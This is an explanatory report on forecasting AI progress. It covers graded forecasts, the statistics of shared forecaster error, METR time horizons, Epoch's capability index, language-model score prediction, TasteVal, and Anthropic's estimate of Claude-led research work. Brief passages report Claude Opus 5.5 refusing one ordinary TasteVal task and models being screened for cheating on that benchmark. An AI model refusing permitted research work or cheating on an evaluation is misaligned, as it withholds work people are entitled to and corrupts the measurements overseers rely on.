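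Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, describes AI research becoming fully automated in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.

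The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. Forecasters with this outlook have also sometimes predicted slower progress than occurred. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that over the previous three to five months, agentic coding had improved faster than its staff expected.

Older evidence is also mixed. In *Through a glass darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander (2023) checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 researcher survey. He concluded that the 352 respondents had got the speed of progress "just right" overall. He was less impressed by the 2022 survey, in which respondents often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached.

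### How the choice of forecasts decides the verdict

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. This public website grades the "loudest" predictions about AI. By 4 September 2026, it had settled five of its 11 entries, and only one of those five had come true.

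In the four misses, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The bold prediction that came true was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The same result is also an example of a panel underestimating AI progress, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given it a 2.3% chance.

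Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different forecasts. A prediction usually becomes famous by being bolder than what most people expect, so many famous predictions will have expected progress too soon. A panel's median leaves out those bold views. People can therefore cite chief executives as evidence that AI is overhyped, or superforecasters as evidence of the reverse.

With only five settled entries, one more can also change the score noticeably. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the mathematical breakthroughs. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the writer Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". It isn't among the ledger's 11 forecasts, and adding it would raise the score from one in five to two in six.

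A forecast's grade also depends on the grading rule. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years and that people should stop training for the job. The ledger's test is whether AI displaced radiologists, and the number of them in the US grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth counts against his advice, but it doesn't measure how well AI reads scans. Two language models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, checked the verdict separately and agreed with it, but they applied the same rule, so their agreement can't show that the rule fits what Hinton said.

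A missed deadline counts as a failure in the ledger, however narrow the miss. Todd is more lenient and finds company leaders only a little too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, he suggests expecting it in six to 18 months.

Todd's comparison has its own slant because most of the measures he reports are benchmarks and revenue, which both rose very fast. He notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Nardo (2026, *Forecasting alpha is running out*) finds a similar divide in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario's technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would become agents, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

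### Models' own forecasts about AI

In *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked 16 leading models of mid-2024 for the probability of AGI by late 2030. The answers ranged from 3% for Reka Core to 47.6% for GPT-4o, with a median of 12.5%. The paper says this closely matches the 2023 researcher survey, which gave a 10% chance by 2027.

The two forecasts match less closely than they seem to, because they are for different years. The survey's combined curve reaches 20% in 2031, so the researchers' forecast for late 2030 was well above the models'. The models' milestone, an AI "comparable to human beings" across a wide range of tasks, was also easier than the survey's.

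Even a real match with the survey would have shown little about skill, because AI Impacts published it in January 2024, months before the study, and models can repeat a survey they have read in training or through search. Davide and colleagues also had the models grade one another's forecasts. The grades were fairly consistent, but models can agree on which forecasts to rate highly without those forecasts being accurate. The team then adjusted the models' weights to bring their combined forecast closer to the experts', which helps only if the experts are right.

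Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI did solve one, so the forecast's squared error is 0.90. Both groups were wrong, which shows that agreement between human and AI forecasters does not guarantee accuracy.

Nobody appears to have published a score for leading forecasting systems on AI questions alone. The organisers of ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments could probably calculate one from questions they have already asked, though the sample would be small. The closest equivalent for people is in an older analysis published by Open Philanthropy, which summarises earlier work showing that Metaculus forecasts about AI were significantly better than chance but worse than the site's average for all questions. The analysis itself looked at a Metaculus tournament with prize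 money, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other signs of progress, such as computing power and the number of papers. If forecasting systems also do worse on AI questions than on questions in general, readers who judge them by their overall record will trust their AI forecasts too much.

### Why averaging can't remove a shared error

Suppose every forecaster makes the same error *s*, plus an individual error that is independent of everyone else's, averages zero and has variance *v*. For the average of *n* forecasts:

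expected squared error = s² + v / n

More forecasters shrink only the second part. Here is the typical error when the individual errors are about 15 points in size:

| Forecasters | No shared error | Everyone also 20 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 20.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 20.0 |

In the right-hand column, the first ten forecasters remove most of the error that averaging can remove, and the next 990 remove little more. The extra forecasts can even mislead, because a thousand forecasts clustered around the wrong number look very convincing.

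The Millennium Prize forecasts illustrate the problem. The top forecasters gave 5% for 2026, Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, and the median LEAP expert gave 10% by 2027 for a slightly easier version of the event. Even if we ignore these differences, any weighted average falls between 5% and 10%, so no choice of weights could have produced a forecast that the event was likely. Extremising makes the forecast worse. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 7%, and raising those odds to the power 1.5 lowers the forecast to 2%.

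Forecasters share errors partly because they share information, such as LEAP's 2% baseline and AI Digest's outdated revenue figure, which misled everyone who trusted them. They can also share habits of thought. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. Sempere suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* that forecasters may have adapted to a long period of comparative technological stagnation. A language model trained on what these people wrote could easily pick up the same habits.

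### Corrections

Sarma and colleagues recommend holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and giving more weight in longer-range forecasts to people who do well. Steinhardt's contest suggests that this weighting could help with forecasts of benchmarks, since it would have favoured the Metaculus crowd over Hypermind's superforecasters.

The evidence for using such weights on long-range questions is poor. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence early scored about the same as those who expected it late. Better weights might therefore improve benchmark forecasts for next year while barely changing the combined AGI date.

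A short track record can also make the worse forecaster look better. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a major catastrophe each year. Until one happens, anyone who says 0% has a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. Each quiet year adds only 0.0004 to the second forecaster's total Brier score, while a catastrophe adds 0.04 more to the first forecaster's total than to the second's. After 50 years with one catastrophe, the better forecaster's total is only 0.02 lower.

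Another possible correction is to adjust the forecasts themselves. An analyst who had seen the tournament results in 2025 might have multiplied superforecasters' odds of fast AI progress by ten. This would have raised their average of 9.7% on the four AI results to about 52%. The same adjustment would have raised the 5% for a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 to 34%, which would have been a much more useful warning.

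The same adjustment, from 5% to 34%, makes the forecast worse whenever the original 5% was right. It improves the expected Brier score only if events of this kind happen more than about 20% of the time, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts. A list of famous surprises can't show how often they happen, because it leaves out the unlikely AI events that didn't happen.

The direction of the error also varies. In the AI Digest survey, the revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 and the public-concern forecast was too high by a factor of 3.2. A rule that raised both would have improved the first and made the second worse. Correcting each kind of question separately makes more sense, but even those corrections may not stay accurate. The older Metaculus forecasts were somewhat too high on economic indicators, whereas recent revenue forecasts have been much too low.

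Todd's rule for company leaders is simple, but he derived it from the same 18 months on which it works well, and a window of six to 18 months is wide. The rule still has to be tested on predictions that leaders make from now on.

The safest correction is to replace outdated starting levels with current ones. This requires no theory about forecasters' biases, and in the revenue case it would have removed 40% of the error. Showing a simple extrapolation of the current trend beside the panel's forecast also helps, since that method matched or beat the human forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

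### Whether a few surprises prove a bias

According to Alexander, some experts don't agree that forecasters have a problem predicting AI progress. When good forecasters give many events a 5% chance, about one in 20 of those events should happen. Surprises about AI also tend to cluster, so several at once may be a single piece of bad luck.

The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the tournament's four AI results were linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would be damning. But all four depended on AI systems becoming much better at reasoning. If they were certain to happen together or not at all, the chance could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the chance ranges from 1 in 500 if the results were independent to 1 in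 12 if they were fully linked. A 1-in-12 surprise doesn't prove bias, so the tournament alone is weak evidence against the experts. The evidence against the superforecasters is stronger but still depends on one development, the improvement in reasoning.

This defence is much weaker for surprises that come one after another. By 2025, LEAP's panelists could see that earlier forecasts of benchmarks had been too low, and they could have raised their own. If well-calibrated forecasters update after each surprise, the chance that progress is at least as fast as their 90th-percentile forecast three times in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A common cause doesn't change this, because each new forecast should already allow for it.

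A fair version of that calculation would count every comparable round, including the 2016 researcher survey and the AI Digest survey, where the forecasts of AI's abilities were about right. The forecasters also changed from round to round. Even so, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and LEAP, which is hard to explain as bad luck. The evidence that experts underestimate progress is weaker, and forecasts of AI's effects on society show no consistent bias to correct.

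More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

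## Predicting and tracking benchmark results with language models

Forecasts are more accurate when they start from current benchmark scores, but someone has to keep those scores up to date. This is getting harder because benchmarks meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months (Stanford HAI, 2026). A trend tracker automates much of this work by using a language model to read new results as they appear and ordinary code to fit a trend to them.

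### From a published score to a trend line

The tracker first searches for new papers, leaderboards and system cards (developers' descriptions of a new model and its test results). For each score, the language model fills in a row with the AI system, its release date, the benchmark, the score, who ran the test, the test conditions and the passage the score came from. Code checks that the passage exists, then groups the rows with matching conditions. Within each group, it keeps only the results that set a record when they came out, because small, cheap models appear all the time and including their results would make progress look slower. It then fits a line through the records.

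Three research teams that used language models to build large datasets from AI papers have reported how well the extraction worked. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) audited 60 test descriptions that a model had written from the papers. The descriptions scored 4.77 out of 5 for being supported by the source but 3.94 for preserving detail. A tracker that relied on such descriptions could miss test conditions.

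*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) found that the most common error was getting the direction of a score wrong, such as treating a higher perplexity as better, although perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The direction of some measures depends on the paper. For example, a high attack success rate is a good result in a paper about a new attack but a bad one in a paper about a defence. After annotators had corrected the examples once, a second group still found errors in 11% of a sample, which fell to 2.5% by the fourth round of checks. A similar project, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), found that about 4% of extracted method summaries were incomplete and 8% were incorrect.

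A tracker can avoid most direction errors by storing the direction of each benchmark once, instead of having the model work it out for every paper. The tracker also needs to revisit old sources. Epoch AI first gave the best OSWorld score for 2025 as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, so a tracker that looked only for new pages would have kept the old figure.

### Test conditions

Two scores on the same benchmark can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with progress:

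| Condition | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Tools | An AI that can run code or search the web may solve problems it couldn't solve otherwise |
| Attempts | An AI with a 30% chance on every problem scores 30% with one attempt, and 83% if any of five independent attempts can count |
| Effort setting | An AI that does more computation before answering usually scores higher |
| Help | Cybench can be run with guidance through subtasks or without it |
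| Tasks included | Some testers run only part of a benchmark |
| Version | Developers remove faulty questions and add harder ones |

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum effort on *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well models design experiments, and the model's results improved at each step. A tracker that compared last year's model at medium effort with this year's at maximum would count the gain from the higher effort setting as progress between models.

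Leaving out tasks can matter just as much. The RE-Bench result for the end of 2025 covered five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The estimated maximum score averaged over all seven is 1.82, but the maximums for single tasks range from 1.25 to 2.53. The highest possible average over five tasks therefore ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are left out.

Refusals are also easy to mishandle. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to do one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated that task as missing rather than entering a zero, which would have recorded the refusal as a lack of ability. As a check, they scored every model on the other seven tasks, and the result barely changed.

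The simplest solution is to keep a separate series for each set of conditions, but then many series have only two or three points. METR and Epoch AI have each built a measure that covers more systems.

### METR's time horizon

To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to how long each task takes people, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Here is an invented AI whose odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long:

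| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 6 hours | 2 | 67% |
| 12 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 0.5 | 33% |

This AI has an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and a 50% time horizon of 12 hours. If a tracker listed one source's 80% figure and then another's 50% figure as if they were the same measure, it would record two doublings that never happened.

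The measure avoids several of the problems above because METR runs the tests itself and a horizon isn't capped at 100%. It still depends on having long enough tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, all in software engineering or research. METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

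The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the original plot showed a doubling every four months. A tracker that used the article's figure would assume much faster growth than the paper reported for the whole period.

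The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

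*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to data from that easier period may overestimate the speed of later progress.

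### Extrapolating a time horizon

If the doubling time stays constant,

later horizon = current horizon × 2^(months passed / doubling time in months)

Suppose the horizon is 3 hours in April 2026, which is close to METR's 80% result for the Mythos preview. December is eight months later:

| Doubling time | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 4 months | 12 hours | 96 hours |

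The two forecasts for December 2026 differ by a factor of 1.8, and those for a year later by a factor of more than four. The estimated doubling time depends largely on which months go into the fit. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. At those rates, 3 hours becomes about 6.7, 7.5 and 10.5 hours by December 2026. A short window shows a recent acceleration sooner, but it contains fewer models, so one unusually good release can change the estimate.

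An error in the starting level has a fairly small effect on forecast dates. If the true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, the whole line shifts by 1.2 doublings, so any milestone arrives about five months earlier with a four-month doubling time, or about eight months earlier with a seven-month one. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead one forecasts.

### Percentages near 0 and 100

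Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so the usual way to extrapolate them is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the score divided by its shortfall from 100%. If the best score rises from 50% to 80% in a year, a straight line through the scores themselves reaches 110% a year later. The odds rose from 1 to 4, so a straight line through their logarithm has them quadrupling every year. They reach 16 after one more year, which is a score of 94%, and 64 after two, which is 98%.

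The scale matters just as much for low scores. If the best AI's score on a benchmark rises from 1% to 4% in a year, progress looks almost flat on an ordinary chart. Extending a straight line through those scores gives 7% after another year and 10% after two, whereas extending a straight line through their log-odds gives 15% and 41%.

The relative size of gains on FrontierMath depends on the scale used. Scores rose from 2% to 24% with the o3 announcement, and later to 40.7%. The two gains are similar in percentage points (22 and 17), but in log-odds the first is more than three times as large as the second (2.7 compared with 0.8).

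Log-odds also cause problems near 0% and 100%. On a benchmark with 500 questions, going from 99% to 99.4% means two more correct answers, which could be luck, but in log-odds it is about as large a step as going from 50% to 63%. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds. The code should therefore use logistic regression to fit the numbers of right and wrong answers, not the converted percentages, so that a few lucky answers don't count for too much.

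An ordinary log-odds line also assumes that a score of 100% is possible. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and finds that the models it has run have together solved only 87% of them. If the real limit is 90%, a curve that approaches 100% will end up ten points too high. The tracker can replace the odds p / (1 − p) with p / (0.9 − p), but this requires an estimate of the limit.

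Unlike benchmark scores, pretraining loss has no ceiling at 100%. It measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but a tracker that followed only loss would miss any progress made during reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

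### Epoch's combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts systems that took different benchmarks on one scale. It gives each system a level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, and looks for the values that best explain all the scores:

log-odds of the score = slope × (ability − difficulty)

The slope belongs to the benchmark and shows how sharply its scores separate strong systems from weak ones. Here is an invented example in which both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The figures in brackets are estimates for tests that nobody ran:

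| System | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| K | 90% | (36%) |
| L | (94%) | 50% |
| M | 80% | 20% |

M was tested on both benchmarks, so its scores show how much harder the second one is. This lets us compare K and L, which were never tested on the same benchmark. L is stronger, although its only measured score is far below K's. As systems approach 100% on old benchmarks, newer ones can replace them, and results stay comparable provided that some systems have been tested on both.

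The index can't correct for every bias in the scores it uses. If one developer always reports results from more attempts than other developers do, its systems will look more capable than they are.

A high index value also doesn't show that a system can do a job. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest index values. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave them and four other models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six met the standard for an employee.

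People also convert the index into time horizons to fill gaps in METR's data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is a good reason to state which kind of task a horizon refers to, but it mixes tidy test tasks with messy real ones, so it doesn't prove that METR measured its own tasks badly.

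### Estimating scores before the test

In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked whether a language model can estimate benchmark results before the test is run. They built their method for a competition in which entrants predict whether an AI system will answer each question of an unseen benchmark correctly.

Claude Opus 5.5 estimated what share of a benchmark's questions an AI system would answer correctly. It received the system's name, developer, release date and settings, a few sample questions, and eight scores from other systems to show the scale. On seven benchmarks, its estimates explained 50% to 89% of the variation in systems' actual scores.

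This percentage measures whether the estimates put systems in the right order and at the right distance from one another. It ignores whether they are too high or too low overall, as three invented systems show:

| System | True score | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| Y | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Z | 80% | 90% | +10 |

Every estimate is at least ten points too high, but the estimates explain 98% of the differences between the true scores because the errors are nearly the same size. The published measure also corrects for noise in the true scores. Estimates like these could still be badly wrong about whether a system will pass 80%.

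Shan and colleagues' other measure, which does include the overall level, is the number of graded answers from the system itself that would give an equally accurate estimate. This number was four on 277 cases from the competition's public benchmarks, where the typical error was 17 percentage points, and eight on 400 newer cases, where the typical error was 13 points. The estimate of four is rough, with a 90% interval from zero to ten.

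A few answers from the system therefore soon become more informative than Claude's estimate. The team combined the two by first moving the estimate a quarter of the way towards 50% and then counting it as four answers:

prediction = (correct answers + 4 × adjusted estimate) / (answers seen + 4)

If Claude's estimate is 80%, the adjusted estimate is 72.5%. If the system then gets one of its first four questions right, the prediction drops to (1 + 2.9) / 8, or 49%. In trial runs of the competition, starting from Claude's estimate gave a Brier score of 0.199 before the first answer, compared with 0.250 for always predicting 50%.

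### Prediction or recall

All seven benchmarks behind the figure of 50% to 89%, and all the systems tested on them, predate Claude Opus 5.5's training cutoff of June 2026, so Claude may have read the scores or learned from reviews which systems were good. Given only the systems' names, Claude put 81.7% of pairs in the right order, compared with 82.0% given the full descriptions. When the team hid a system's identity, Claude's estimates were nearly as poor as guessing the same value every time.

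Shan and colleagues therefore compared systems released before and after each model's cutoff. The table shows how many more pairs each model ordered correctly than a simple rule that ranks newer systems higher:

| Model making the estimates | Systems from before its cutoff | Systems from after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +21 points | −4 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +16 points | +8 points |
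| GPT-6.2 Sol | +10 points | +7 points |

The first row uses different benchmarks from the other two, so the rows aren't comparable. All three models lost some of their advantage. Recall is one possible reason, but newer systems are also harder to rank even for a model with no memory of their scores. A statistical model that uses only facts such as the version number, developer and release date got worse by about as much as Claude did.

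On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, Claude beat the release-date rule by only two points, with a 90% interval from −1 to +6. For new systems, the most accurate method was to rank them by their published scores on other benchmarks, which put 83% of pairs in the right order. So if a new system already has some scores, using them, as Epoch's index does, is better than asking a language model to predict the system's performance from its name.

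Park and colleagues tested the opposite case, with familiar systems and unfamiliar benchmarks. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, removed the name of each benchmark, and asked GPT-5 to predict the score from a description of the test. Its average error was 14.7 points on results from 2023–2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025, after GPT-5's cutoff. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0.

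The similar error in both periods suggests that GPT-5 wasn't mainly remembering scores. Many of the 2025 results came from older benchmarks, on which earlier papers may already have tested the same models, so GPT-5 could have remembered some of those scores. But its error was only slightly larger on new benchmarks (15.1 points compared with 14.7). In a small comparison, seven PhD students were off by 19.6 points on average, and GPT-5 did better on the same questions.

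An error of 15 points is too large for tracking progress, since it is nearly as large as the whole gain in FrontierMath scores in 2025 after o3. Park and colleagues recommend using such estimates to decide which benchmarks are worth building. GPT-5 also had an advantage because it was predicting the scores of much older models, whose abilities people had written about at length. Forecasts of AI progress are about systems that nobody has described yet, and neither study shows that a language model can predict their scores.

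### Which research idea will work

Predicting research results would be even more useful, since it could show where progress will come from. Wen and colleagues gave models two ideas from the same paper, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which did better on most of the benchmarks. At least one idea in each test pair came out after the models' knowledge cutoff.

GPT-4.1 with access to older papers was right on 51.9% of the 1,585 pairs. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, it reached 77%. (The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and marked inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed afresh each time would get only 25%.)

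On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, though Wen and colleagues call it a large margin. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact gives 60%, only two pairs behind the system. The system also got 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, whose results it can't have seen. This is some evidence that it can predict results rather than recall them, though the sample is small.

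Mule and colleagues reached almost the same accuracy, 77.1%, with a much smaller model, while GPT-5 without special training got 61.1%. They took pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and split them so that the training and test ideas came from the same years. The main test therefore measures whether a model can judge new pairs from the years covered by its training pairs, not how well it would judge next year's ideas. Some of the results may also have been in the models' original training data.

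TasteVal gives better protection against recall because Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and haven't released them. In one part of the study, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments, given a description of each experiment and the earlier experiments in the same series with their results. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the error relative to how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.61, and random variation between repeat runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed roughly half of the gap between these two figures. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030.

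### Two trends from the same experiments

The main part of TasteVal tests how a model chooses which experiments to run. A separate AI writes the code, so that programming skill affects the result less. Each model gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for each of eight tasks. The 24 human experts had the same limit per task, and at least two of them worked on each task. The main measure is a multiplier that compares how much computing time the model and the best expert need to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours when the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2.

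Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But final scores in the same experiments, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

Both trends can be right. Late in a project, improvements usually come slowly, so a slightly better model may reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. A tracker that stored only "TasteVal doubling time: 3 months" would lose the distinction between the two trends, and the choice between them matters for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

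The tasks also suit AI well because each has a clear score that takes little time to calculate. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks.

### Claude's ratings of its own share of the work

Some kinds of progress have no benchmark, so developers have started asking language models to rate them. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's stated purpose in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is to let the public see to what extent AI is building its successors.

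*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, and describes how Anthropic measured this. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 542 entries. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of the task from a general instruction and people supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous, and more than 90% was at least a collaboration with AI.

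Using a separate Claude as the rater stops a model from approving its own findings, but the ratings still aren't independent because both models may make the same mistakes. Validation would be stronger if staff rated a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor these measures.

Even a fairly accurate rater could get the total badly wrong. Suppose Claude really leads 15% of the work. If the rater recognises 90% of those tasks but also counts 15% of the others as led by Claude, the reported share is

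0.90 × 15% + 0.15 × 85% = 26%

The February result is somewhat reassuring because, if the same rater produced it, that rater can't have wrongly counted more than about 1% of tasks at that time. But there were probably few borderline cases in February, and there would have been many more by August, when AI was taking part in nearly everything. Raters are also most likely to disagree about whether AI was collaborating or leading.

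The records may favour Claude because an AI agent logs almost everything it does in writing, while a researcher can drop a bad idea in conversation without leaving a record. The task list could also distort the trend. It came from July, so if Anthropic used it for February too, the list left out work that had disappeared by the summer. If a newer Claude rated the later month, part of the increase could come from the change of rater. Using the same model to rate both months would avoid this.

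It is hard to say how good models are at this kind of rating. Newsroom America reports that METR found them worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Who did most of a programming task is a more factual question, so models may do better at it. Jaffe and Sherburn used Opus 5.5 to look for cheating in TasteVal, then checked by hand every case it flagged. Checking flagged cases removes false alarms but can't reveal cheating that the model missed.

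### Outside measurements of the same progress

METR has also examined how AI affects Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

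The estimated doubling in speed and the 26% measure different things. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. A doubling would also require help with the rest of the work, or some other source of speedup.

The estimate is also uncertain, and summaries quote different ranges. Lorica gives 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3. A tracker needs separate fields for the two ranges, since the first comes from changing the method and the second from statistical uncertainty. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic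 in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In an experiment, nobody has to rate how much AI contributed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure measures the gain from using a newer model on one task, not the gain from using AI at all. Repeating the experiment with each new release would give a tracker a series of results that doesn't depend on a model's rating of its own work.

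## Checking a synthesis made by a language model

A synthesis can contain wrong values, leave out forecasts, misreport experts' reasons or depend on incidental choices of wording, and no single check finds all of these problems. It makes sense to start with the records, because every later step depends on them.

### Comparing records with their sources

The person checking draws records at random and compares every field of each one with the source. Checking only the first rows isn't enough, because they often come from the best-known sources, which a model probably gets right most often.

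If a share *p* of all records contain an error, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5% and a sample of 60, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So if a sample of 60 has no errors, the error rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. The general shortcut is called the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate = 3 / number of records checked

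It therefore takes 300 clean records to bring the limit down to 1%. The rule applies only when the sample has no errors. One error in 60 raises the limit to just under 8%.

An audit that finds no errors in a sample can still miss many in a large dataset. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) used models to collect quotations from 210 articles on cognitive science. A script removed any quotations that didn't match the articles, leaving 6,858. A manual audit of 70 of these found no errors, but by the rule of three, up to 4.3% of the quotations, or nearly 300, could still be wrong. The script makes such a high number unlikely, but neither check could show whether the models had understood the quotations.

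A user should also check every record that has a large effect on the result, whatever the random sample shows. In a short table, it is easier to check everything, as RAND's team did with its references.

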